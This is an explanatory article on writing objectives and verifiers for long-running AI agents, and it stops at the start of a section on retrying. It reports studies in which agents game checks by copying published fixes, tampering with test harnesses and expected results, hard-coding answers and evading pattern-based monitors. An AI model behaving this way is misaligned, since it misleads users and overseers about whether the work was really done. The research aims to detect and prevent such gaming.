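# How to specify objectives for long-running AI agents

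## What a long-running agent is given as its objective

A long-running AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task for hours or days while its user does something else. At the start, the user gives the agent a written objective and usually a way to check its work, such as a set of automated tests. The agent has little else to go on until the user comes back. Engineers and scientists therefore face the practical question of how to write objectives and checks that get users what they actually wanted. AI safety researchers have long studied the same problem in systems that score well on a measure but miss its purpose.

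### The loop, the window and the harness

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act on what it produces. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or something stops it. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, keeps the records, runs the checks and restarts the loop.

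Everything a model reads at a given step must fit in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Some windows hold about a million tokens, but a job with many tool calls can fill even those, according to the engineering notes in *Building an internal agent*. Even before the window is full, models recall details less accurately as the text grows.

One remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the history so far, then opens a new context window that starts with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool output. The new window also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that compacting too aggressively can lose details that turn out to matter later.

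The other remedy is to start again with an empty window and rely on notes. Each such stretch of work is a session, and a long task takes many. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Only the files carry over from one session to the next. In Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial for academic laboratories, one file holds the project brief, which the harness gives the model in every session. A second file records the state of the work, including finished tasks, accuracy at checkpoints and, most important, the approaches that failed and why. Without a record of those failures, later sessions try the same approaches again.

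An agent in its thirtieth hour works from a written record of the user's request because it doesn't remember the request itself. The agent may have written some of that record, and it no longer has anything the user mentioned that the record left out. Each rewriting can also change the objective slightly, a problem researchers call goal drift.

### How long agents now work alone

Published figures on long-running agents measure different things, and the simplest is running time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, it rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

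Agents that run unattended work on a much larger scale than those interactive sessions. Anthropic's tutorial mentions a team of Claude agents that needed roughly 2,000 sessions to build a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. OpenAI measures its own use in "agent workdays" of eight hours of continuous work. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents put in 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day, up from half a workday earlier in the year.

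Other figures measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a related number called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% (or 80%) of the time. People regularly misread it as the time an agent can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects this and adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

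The commentator Ramez Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on internal tasks of about 16 minutes, while extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a length about 33 times greater. The gap exists partly because METR bases task lengths on the times of people new to each project, who may take up to ten times as long as an insider, and partly because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

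METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate, unlike most work. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work holistically instead of by algorithm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a newer test in which models had to design evaluations for METR's staff. The staff judged none of the evaluations useful, though the latest models have moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it. How much an agent can do alone probably depends a good deal on how precisely someone can define success.

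### Intent, specification, verifier and signal

"The objective" can mean the intent, the specification, the verifier or the signal. For example, a woman goes abroad for the winter and leaves boxes of family photographs in her cellar. The intent is what the person who sets the task wants, including the parts she never writes down. Here, she wants to find the photographs undamaged in spring. The specification is the written statement of the objective, its constraints and how success will be checked. Here, it is a note asking her house-sitter to keep the cellar's humidity below 60%. The verifier is any procedure that returns a pass, a fail or a score, in this case a hygrometer that measures the cellar's humidity and sends a reading to an app once a day. The signal is what the house-sitter acts on, which is the green or red dot he sees in the app.

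Suppose a pipe drips onto one of the boxes. The humidity stays at 55% and the house-sitter has done everything the note required, but the photographs are ruined. The specification did not capture the intent. Suppose instead that the hygrometer stands next to the dehumidifier and shows 50% while the far corner is at 75%. The note was adequate, but the verifier was wrong. In a third case, the hygrometer is well placed but its battery dies, and the app keeps showing last Tuesday's green dot. Each fault needs a different repair. Moving the hygrometer, for example, would not protect the photographs from the dripping pipe.

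OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* is a guide to a feature that keeps the company's coding agent, Codex, working towards one objective across many turns. In its running example, the agent has to bring the checkout latency of an online service below 120 milliseconds at the 95th percentile (95 of every 100 requests must finish within that time) and keep the correctness tests passing. The intent is presumably that customers do not wait when they pay. The verifier is a benchmark together with the test suite. The signal is whatever reaches the context window, either the benchmark's printed output or, after a compaction, a line in a summary recording that the tests passed, which may be out of date.

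*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes failures in which agents mark features as complete without testing them end to end, and later sessions see the progress so far and declare the whole project finished. The later sessions act on an earlier session's note, not on a wrong answer from a verifier.

OpenAI's guide tries to close these gaps through the wording of the objective. Besides the outcome and the evidence that will prove it, a strong objective covers what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should stop and report that it is stuck. The guide also says an agent should not count the work as complete just because it believes it is probably done. Even so, the model itself marks the objective complete after auditing the evidence.

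A simpler device in Anthropic's tutorial, the "Ralph loop", sends the agent back to work each time it stops until it writes "DONE", up to 20 times in the tutorial's example. This helps with agents that quit early. But if nothing else checks the result, the loop will accept the work of an agent that mistakenly believes it has finished.

Even a verifier that runs correctly can be a poor measure of what was intended. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has models repair real software projects and scores the repairs with automated tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, for poor code quality and breaches of project conventions. Maintainers also reject many human contributions, so the tests' shortcomings do not explain all of these rejections. Still, the maintainers clearly did not consider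 passing the tests enough to make a change good.

### Reward in training, check in deployment

A test suite that checks an agent's work can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, a model attempts a task many times and a verifier, such as the test suite, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. If V(run) is the score of one complete attempt, training searches for the θ that gives the highest average V(run). The intent behind the task is part of this objective only to the extent that whoever built V captured it in the score.

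In deployment θ stays fixed, and V only determines whether the agent should continue the current run or whether the user should accept its result.

The same flaw can therefore do much more harm in training than in deployment. Suppose a test suite passes any program that prints the expected answers, even if the answers are hard-coded. In deployment, an agent that hard-codes them leaves one user with a useless program, and a user who notices can discard it and fix the suite. In training, the hard-coded answers earn full marks, and the update makes the model slightly more likely to do the same again. Over many thousands of attempts, this can become a habit that the model carries into work for people who have never seen the faulty suite. Fixing the suite afterwards does not remove the habit, which has to be trained out.

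The line between training and deployment is somewhat blurred. An agent that retries twenty times against one check is also searching for whatever passes, though only within a single run, and a flaw in a company-wide harness will spoil every job that uses it. But the person who writes an objective for a run controls only the deployment side, since what the model learned about checks in training is already fixed.

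### Why length makes specification harder

A person can make up for a poor specification by reading the result of a short task, but mostly cannot do so on a long one. At OpenAI, agents do 5.7 workdays of work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, which is more than anyone could follow. By mid-October, over two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

Human supervision also decreases in other settings. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One reason it gives is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can still contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

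A longer run also gives early errors more time to spread. Anthropic's tutorial describes a run in which Claude spent a few days building a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like. A subtle error in the module for recombination, the period when the first atoms formed, silently shifts the next quantity in the calculation, which shifts the one after that. A check on the final output can show that something is wrong without showing where. The agent found such errors by comparing intermediate values with those of CLASS, an established solver. This worked because CLASS was a trusted reference for the intermediate steps as well as the final output, and most tasks have no such reference.

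A specification also omits decisions that nobody foresaw. When Anthropic studied why Claude Code stops on its own, it found that 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. (Claude classified the stops, so the percentages are approximate.) Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these questions concern something the specification left open. If the user is asleep, the agent either waits until morning or picks an answer and builds on it. Over several days, those answers can shape the product more than the brief did.

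### Two demands on an objective

An objective for a long-running agent has to meet two requirements. After any bounded stretch of the run, a person or a system should be able to tell whether the work has actually moved closer to its goal. The agent also should not be able to pass the checks while missing the intent, which is a proxy win whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

A task can meet the second demand but not the first. A proof checker that has been given the right theorem accepts only a correct proof and is very hard to fool. But it helps little on the second day of a five-day attempt, because it rejects an unfinished proof whether that proof is one step from completion or worthless.

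The reverse case is harder to notice because everything looks healthy while it happens. In the checkout example, say the agent brings latency down from 180 milliseconds to 135, and then to 118. Anyone can reproduce these gains by running the benchmark again. But if every basket in the benchmark holds a single item and real customers buy twenty, the agent may have sped up small orders at the expense of large ones. Checks on local progress can establish that latency fell and that the agent's work caused it, but however often they are repeated, they can't establish that the benchmark still measures what the user wanted.

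## Verifiers that judge the end result and verifiers that judge the whole run

In the checkout example, the latency benchmark and the correctness tests run against the finished code, so they give the same result whether the agent worked out the solution or downloaded someone else's. Some verifiers also examine how the agent produced the code, which catches some failures but creates others.

### What a verifier takes as its input

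A run is a sequence of states and actions:

s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …, s_T

Here s₀ is the agent's working environment at the start (its files, databases and running programs), a₀ is its first action, s₁ is the environment after that action, and s_T is the environment at the end. A verifier of the end result is a function v(s_T) of the last state alone. A verifier functional V[run] takes the whole sequence of states and actions as input. A functional is a function whose input is a function or path. For example, the length of a walk is a functional because it depends on the whole route, so two walks that end at the same door can have different lengths.

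Engineers who build agents usually talk about judging the trajectory, the trace or the transcript. The taxonomy of coding-agent verifiers in *SWE-Critix* (2026) separates those that look only at the outcome from "process-oriented" ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. "Trajectory-level verifier" is a less reliable label, because in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) it means a verifier that chooses among several complete runs by their outcomes.

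A verifier can accept work that doesn't satisfy the intent, which is a false pass, or reject work that does, which is a false fail. If a condition is added to a verifier, a run must pass both the old check and the new one, so the new verifier accepts only runs that the old one would have accepted. The added condition can therefore only reduce false passes and only increase false fails, if it changes them at all. This applies to any condition on how the agent reaches the result, even one that sounds sensible.

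### Four ways to score a run

| Form | Formula | Memory needed from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final state only | V[run] = v(s_T) | None |
| Sum of step scores | V[run] = Σ r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all t | The total so far |
| Condition at every step | V[run] = min c(s_t, a_t) over all t | The lowest value so far |
| Order of events | V[run] = 1 if a small automaton ends in an accepting state, otherwise 0 | The automaton's current state |

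Adding up step scores is standard in reinforcement learning, usually with less weight on later rewards. Step scores allow partial credit. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that a final test gives the same zero to an agent that reproduced the bug and found the faulty module but never finished as to one that browsed unrelated files. They instead score unfinished runs with a weighted average, Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k, where each r_k marks one criterion (for example, whether the agent checked for regressions after editing) and w_k is its weight. In their training experiments, these scores put pairs of runs in the same order as the final tests only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Summing also lets many good steps outweigh one terrible step. An agent that deletes a customer's records and then writes excellent documentation may still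 end with a positive total.

Taking the minimum prevents that. Let c equal 1 when a condition holds at a step and 0 when it doesn't. The minimum over the run is 1 only if the condition, which a later section calls an invariant, held at every step. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) builds such a verifier for τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers. The verifier multiplies the benchmark's own pass mark by six others, each 0 or 1. Four check the agent's procedure, which requires it to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it tells the customer it has done, and report only data it has retrieved. The other two check whether the agent respects the customer's stated wishes and answers the customer's questions.

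Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes, depending on the model, failed at least one of these marks. The ranking of models also changed. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% to Kimi-K2-Thinking's 61% on the original measure, but 16% to Kimi-K2-Thinking's 27% on the stricter one. A language model did most of the judging, so Cao and colleagues reread all 131 affected airline runs and upheld about 94% to 95% of the verdicts. They reread only runs that the judge had failed, so their check doesn't measure how often the judge overlooked violations.

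Some requirements concern the order of actions. Suppose an agent must back up a database before restructuring it. A final check that looks for a restructured database and a backup file will pass a run that made the backup afterwards, when it was too late to be useful. A small automaton can enforce the order. It starts in the state "no current backup" and moves to "backed up" when a backup completes. The run passes if the agent restructures the database in the "backed up" state and fails if it does so in the "no current backup" state. If anyone writes new data after the backup, the automaton returns to "no current backup".

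Reinforcement learning researchers call this construction a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a rule δ_u that picks the next state from the current one and the events just observed, and a rule δ_r that sets the reward. A separate labelling function turns the raw environment into events such as "backup completed". In the paper's example, an agent in an office earns a reward of 1 if it fetches coffee and delivers it without stepping on any decorations. Because the number of states is finite, a reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can tell apart. It can enforce "at most five payments" with a small number of states, but it can't enforce "as many approvals as deletions" when the number of deletions has no limit.

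### Folding the history into a log

Whether the run in the backup example passes depends on what happened earlier. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of reward non-Markovian, and *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) defines it as a function of the whole history of states and actions. Reward machines, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, keep just enough memory of that history to make the reward ordinary again. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this works when the agent acts on pairs of an environment state and a machine state (S × U) instead of on the environment state alone (S).

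The same trick works for any functional. Let the harness append every action and its result to a log L, so that the final state is the pair (s_T, L_T). Since the log contains the run, some function v* gives

V[run] = v*(s_T, L_T)

and the verifier of the whole run has become a verifier of the end result. The right-hand column of the table shows how short the log can be for simpler forms.

A verifier that judges the whole run needs a log that the agent can't edit. An agent with ordinary permissions can change a backup file's timestamp, and the progress notes that agents leave for later sessions are editable too. The log must also cover the relevant channel. If the harness records commands but not network traffic, the log will show that a script ran but not that it downloaded a solution.

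An agent may still be able to tamper with its verifier when the two run in separate places. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, graded agents' work in a fresh sandbox and copied over only the agent's output. In one task, a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, that output included the whole working folder, so an agent could put its own tests there and they would replace the real ones. The fix was to copy only the implementation file and add tests that the agent couldn't touch. A log in the agent's working folder is open to the same attack.

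### Two runs that end in the same patch

Suppose two agents receive the same bug report. One reproduces the bug, traces it to a missing check, adds the check and runs the tests. The other searches the web for the report's title, finds the fix published by the project's maintainers and copies it. The two patches (sets of code changes) are identical.

Both runs end with the same code, so any verifier v(s_T) gives both agents the same verdict, however good its tests are. A functional of the whole run can tell them apart, for example by requiring that no action fetches the published fix. An ordering rule such as "reproduce the bug before the first edit" is weaker, because the copying agent can reproduce the bug and then copy the fix anyway.

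Whether the copied patch is a problem depends on the purpose of the task. A shop owner who wants the bug gone would not mind it, and may prefer it because the maintainers have reviewed it. For a laboratory that wants to measure or train the agent's debugging skill, it is a false pass.

Copying of this kind is common. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that developers have since fixed. A second model read each run without being told whether it had passed, and classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found it in the project's stored history, which still included later changes.

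Jain's team then closed both routes by deleting the stored history before the agent started and blocking the network except for a list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drop for Opus is much smaller than the share of its passes that relied on retrieval, so it could apparently have solved most of the tasks where it copied the answer. Sealing the environment also makes a plain v(s_T) sufficient again, because the unwanted path no longer exists. But sealing works only for paths that somebody has thought to close, and it also blocks legitimate uses of the web.

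Evidence from the middle of a run can also show that the result is wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones and computers, describes an agent that chose a park and gave an answer that read well. A map on the screen 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of three judges passed the run anyway. A good enough check of the answer would have caught this mistake, unlike the copying, which no check of the patch could have caught.

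### When the path should not matter

Anthropic advises teams to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its engineers found that checks for specific tool calls in a specific order broke easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, and recommends looser checks of whether the agent solved the problem safely.

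Anthropic also gives examples of how much false fails can distort results. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. In another test, the same model found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the test marked it as a failure. Most of these faults were in checks of the result, which suggests that checking every step as well would introduce many more.

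Some high violation rates are less alarming than they look because they include violations that may not affect the outcome. The tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score for the final state. One frequent violation, which occurred in 128 of 140 runs, was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The rules forbade this, but it need not change the customer's booking. A verifier that failed every such run would reject a lot of good work.

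Judges of the whole run also disagree about how strict to be. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned. The two agreed on 34, but κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25 because one label was so common that they would often have agreed by chance. The same person was stricter in all five disagreements.

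A workable test for each requirement about how the agent works is whether the user would reject the same result reached another way. Most requirements about tools, order and technique fail this test and should be removed, but some pass. For example, Anthropic describes a customer-service check that requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep refunds to $100 or less. A run that refunds the right customer without an identity check should still fail, because the next customer may be an impostor.

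### The Qwen team's study

The fullest account of building run-level checks into training is *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team judges verifiers on three properties. Scalability is whether a verifier can produce judgments at the scale training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the intent the judgments reflect. Robustness is whether they stay accurate on varied and adversarial inputs, including the output of a model that is training against them. The team argues that most verifiers have two of the three. Automated tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the intent. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but cannot review enough output.

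The team tried four kinds of verifier, chosen to suit different tasks. For web pages, a judge that clicked through the page in a live browser worked better in training than judges that read source code and screenshots, because models learned to get higher scores from those judges by writing longer and longer code. For everyday programming help, the team used what users wrote next as feedback, drawing on 125,528 recorded conversations. After the opening requests, 3.5% of rounds were positive and 20.0% were negative. For whole projects built from a description, an agent evaluated the code itself, a method covered in the later discussion of who writes the checks.

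The fourth kind was a test suite for repairs to existing software. The team classified the shortcuts that an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, took during training, and compared the pass rate of runs containing each shortcut with the overall rate of 59.99%.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code to suit the tests it can read | 30.00% | 51.62% |
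| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's stored history for the later fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Decides what to submit by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Alters test settings or the environment they run in | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| External fix lookup | Searches the web for the bug report or its fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
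| Solution artifact retrieval | Fetches or applies the published patch itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Only the two behaviours that bring in outside information are associated with a higher pass rate. The team had already removed later changes from the stored history and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it, and it takes the low pass rates in the other rows as a sign that this hardening worked. The table isn't enough to show this, because agents may take shortcuts mostly when they are stuck, in which case the low pass rates reflect hard tasks. The correlations are tiny, between −0.113 and +0.054.

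The labels are debatable too. In one example of test-oracle tampering, the agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests, then put a new file in the test folder to reproduce a bug. The team concedes that the file may have served only to reproduce the bug. It calls all seven behaviours "hacking-susceptible", a weaker charge than cheating.

Since hardening the environment could not stop an agent from looking things up, the team added a monitor of the whole run. It logs commands, network access, use of the project history, files opened and edited, and the final patch. If the log matches a suspicious pattern, such as opening the original fix online, the monitor reduces the reward. The reward therefore depends on both the final state and every step taken to reach it. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs, and the team adds any new shortcuts that recur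 to the list of patterns.

The team measured the effect on three versions of SWE-bench. It called a pass "hacked" if the monitor had raised an alarm during the run and "clean" otherwise. On average, the rate of hacked passes was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it, while the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could stay high late in training while the clean rate collapsed.

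The two rates add up to the ordinary pass rate, which fell from 68.79% to 61.09%. The improvement therefore depends entirely on the monitor correctly identifying which passes to discount, and the same monitor supplied the penalty during training. A model trained against the monitor learns not to trigger it, either by solving tasks honestly or by finding shortcuts that match no pattern, and both count as clean. The regular updates make undetected shortcuts less likely, but only if the reviewing agent can recognise them.

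The rise in the clean rate may also overstate the gain in skill. An unmonitored run that looked up the fix counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task alone, and Cursor's results suggest that models often can. Part of the 20-point gain could therefore come from the model no longer looking up answers it did not need. A fairer comparison would count ordinary passes for both versions of the model in a sealed environment with no access to the fix, but the team does not report one.

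### Whether verifiers must be rebuilt as models improve

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models grow more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding verifiers alongside the models. Its premise is that every verifier is a proxy for the intent. This is hard to dispute for ordinary software, and the team found examples when it reviewed its training tasks. One task's full instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for bitwise operators. Another task's tests required the program to reproduce a typing error. Proof checking is the main exception, because the goal there is to pass the check on the right theorem.

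The team also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This rules out a verifier that is right about all programs. But a verifier that accepts only programs with a checkable proof never passes one that violates the written specification, though it will fail some that meet it. The theorem also applies regardless of the programmer's skill, so it gives no reason to expect a fixed verifier to get worse as the programmer improves.

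The premise about skill is that stronger models exploit a fixed verifier more. The best evidence on this comes from Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, who audited 3,810 passing runs. On SWE-bench Pro, they compared models on tasks that all of them had passed. The share of those tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. It rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

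Some of the fall at Anthropic occurred because Fable 5.1 failed tasks that Fable 5 had passed by cheating, but the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both passed. The runs did not all use the same settings, so the figures can't isolate the cause, but they do show that a more capable model can exploit a flawed benchmark less. Greater capability makes more exploits available, and whether a model uses them presumably depends on how its developer trained it. A verifier that relies on the model's restraint is still weak, because the next model may lack that restraint.

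Besides exploitation, the Qwen team worries about saturation, where a verifier can lose its value because the model passes nearly everything and the score no longer separates better work from worse. This stalls training, but it isn't a problem for someone who wants one task done and only needs it to pass.

The last premise is that repairs don't last. The Qwen team updated its patterns throughout training but did not compare them with a frozen set, so its experiment cannot show that the updates were necessary. Luo and colleagues found in three case studies that a patch could block one recorded exploit while leaving the same information reachable by another route, which supports the team's view. Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly. They had weaker models attack and repair verifiers in turn, then had stronger models attack the repaired verifiers. Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5 could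 cheat on 295 tasks across three benchmarks. Afterwards, 201 of those tasks (68%) withstood three further attempts each.

Repeated repair worked better than one large repair. On the Terminal Bench tasks, an Opus 5 attacker that could read the verifier's code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after repeated repairs, compared with 72.5% after a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks. Honest solutions also passed more often after repeated repairs (91.2%) than after the single repair (83.0%). The same model made all the repairs, so the gain came from extra effort, and verifiers can be at least partly prepared for a stronger model before it arrives.

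A verifier for a single run has to hold up against only one unchanging model, and only for the length of that run. An agent that can read the verifier's code, for example by opening the checking script during the run, is much more likely to defeat it. When Opus 5 attacked the same repaired Terminal Bench verifiers without access to their code, it succeeded in 12.1% of attempts, about a fifth of its success rate with access.

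## Proxy wins and why they grow with the length of the task

Proxy wins, which pass the check without achieving the intent, come about in quite different ways and need different remedies.

Some proxy wins are deliberate exploits. In one test from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to design a protein that binds to a given target so that a manager can judge the agent's ability. After the checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs, the model looked for a colleague's submitted sequences. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, because using them would misrepresent its abilities, and then opened the file in its next action.

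Other proxy wins come from honest mistakes that the check doesn't catch. Suppose the agent in the checkout example rewrites the price calculation and every test passes, but the new code charges customers who pay in Japanese yen a hundred times too much. The yen has no decimal places, and none of the tests use it.

A metric can also improve when the thing it is meant to measure does not. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had agents work unsupervised on a real production task. The agents had to use a noisy machine transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone had recited, and split the transcript by verse. They had 258 recordings, a script that scored their program (0 is perfect and an empty program scores 2) and an instruction to keep any change that lowered the score. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to 30 experiments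 or one hour.

All six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. Codex continued and reached 0.007, but its final programs had between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers. One of them mapped a single garbled transcript to its answer. The instructions did not forbid this, and the failure report printed the correct verses after each miss.

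Askarbekuly's team then repeated the experiment with four changes. It scored the finished programs on 107 held-out recordings that the agents never saw, told the agents about this test, removed the answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coded verses disappeared. Codex still reduced its error on the visible recordings to nearly zero in two of three runs, but the extra tuning neither helped nor hurt it on the held-out ones. Codex's programs were better than Claude's at finding and splitting verses in the held-out recordings, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, though one of them mistook ordinary speech for recitation, which Claude's never did. The team made the four changes together, so the results don't show which of them stopped the memorising.

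### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

The regressional variant needs only measurement noise. Suppose an agent writes a hundred equally fast versions of the checkout code, and the benchmark's readings scatter around the true running time with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. The best of the hundred readings will be about 5 milliseconds faster than the true time. The best of ten would be only about 3 milliseconds faster, so an agent that tries more versions reports a larger imaginary gain.

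In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not at extreme values. Cutting latency from 180 milliseconds to 120 probably takes better code, but getting it down to 5 may require skipping the fraud check. In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Software with many tests may have fewer bugs because careful teams write more tests. An agent told to raise the number of tests can add a thousand that check nothing, without fixing any bugs.

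The adversarial variant requires another party that has its own goal, knows the measure, and acts to score well on it. A model that training has rewarded for passing checks can itself be that party, for example when it searches for the answer file instead of working out the answer.

A longer task gives the agent more attempts, and so more scores that are high by luck and more chances to find a flaw in the check. The extremal variant depends instead on how far the agent pushes the measured value.

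### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* whether a proxy can be immune to all this. They compare policies. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns. Let J_true be the average under the reward that expresses the intent, and J_proxy the average under the reward that the check pays out. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

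J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and is actually a loss. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their main theorem covers the case where the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones. Unless the proxy or the true reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. In that case, any proxy that only approximates the true ranking can therefore be hacked.

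The reason is that a policy's average reward adds up, over all states and actions, how often the policy takes each action in each state times the reward for doing so. The average proxy reward and the average true reward are therefore both linear in those frequencies, like two tilted planes above the same floor. Unless the planes rise in exactly the same direction, a step in some direction raises one and lowers the other. In the checkout example, such a step might save two more milliseconds on baskets with one item and lose five on baskets with twenty.

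Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if the agent has only a finite set of policies, and they don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. A pass/fail test can be such a proxy. Suppose an agent can deliver a useless design (worth 0 to the user), an adequate one (worth 1) or an excellent one (worth 10), and a test gives 0 to the useless design and 1 to the other two. The test never scores a worse design above a better one.

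The test can rank policies wrongly when the agent isn't certain to succeed. If the agent aims for the excellent design, gets it nine times in ten, and otherwise delivers the useless one, its work is worth 9 on average and scores 0.9. If it always delivers the adequate design, its work is worth 1 and scores 1, so the policy worth one ninth as much gets the higher score. Real agents nearly always face this uncertainty, because they don't know in advance which approach will work.

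The theorem is stricter than most users need. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only two policies it misorders both perform terribly, if the loss is tiny, or if no agent would find the higher-scoring policy, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how likely a given run is to end in a proxy win. It assumes that the intent is a sum of rewards for single steps. A rule such as "back up before restructuring" fits this form only if the state includes the log. It also assumes that a fixed true reward exists, although people often discover what they want when they see the first result.

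A proof checker with the right theorem is unhackable because passing the check is equivalent to doing what the user intended. Where no such check exists, the unhackability theorem leaves two options. The user can restrict the agent's available policies, for example by cutting off network access, or limit how hard the agent searches.

### Retrying until something passes

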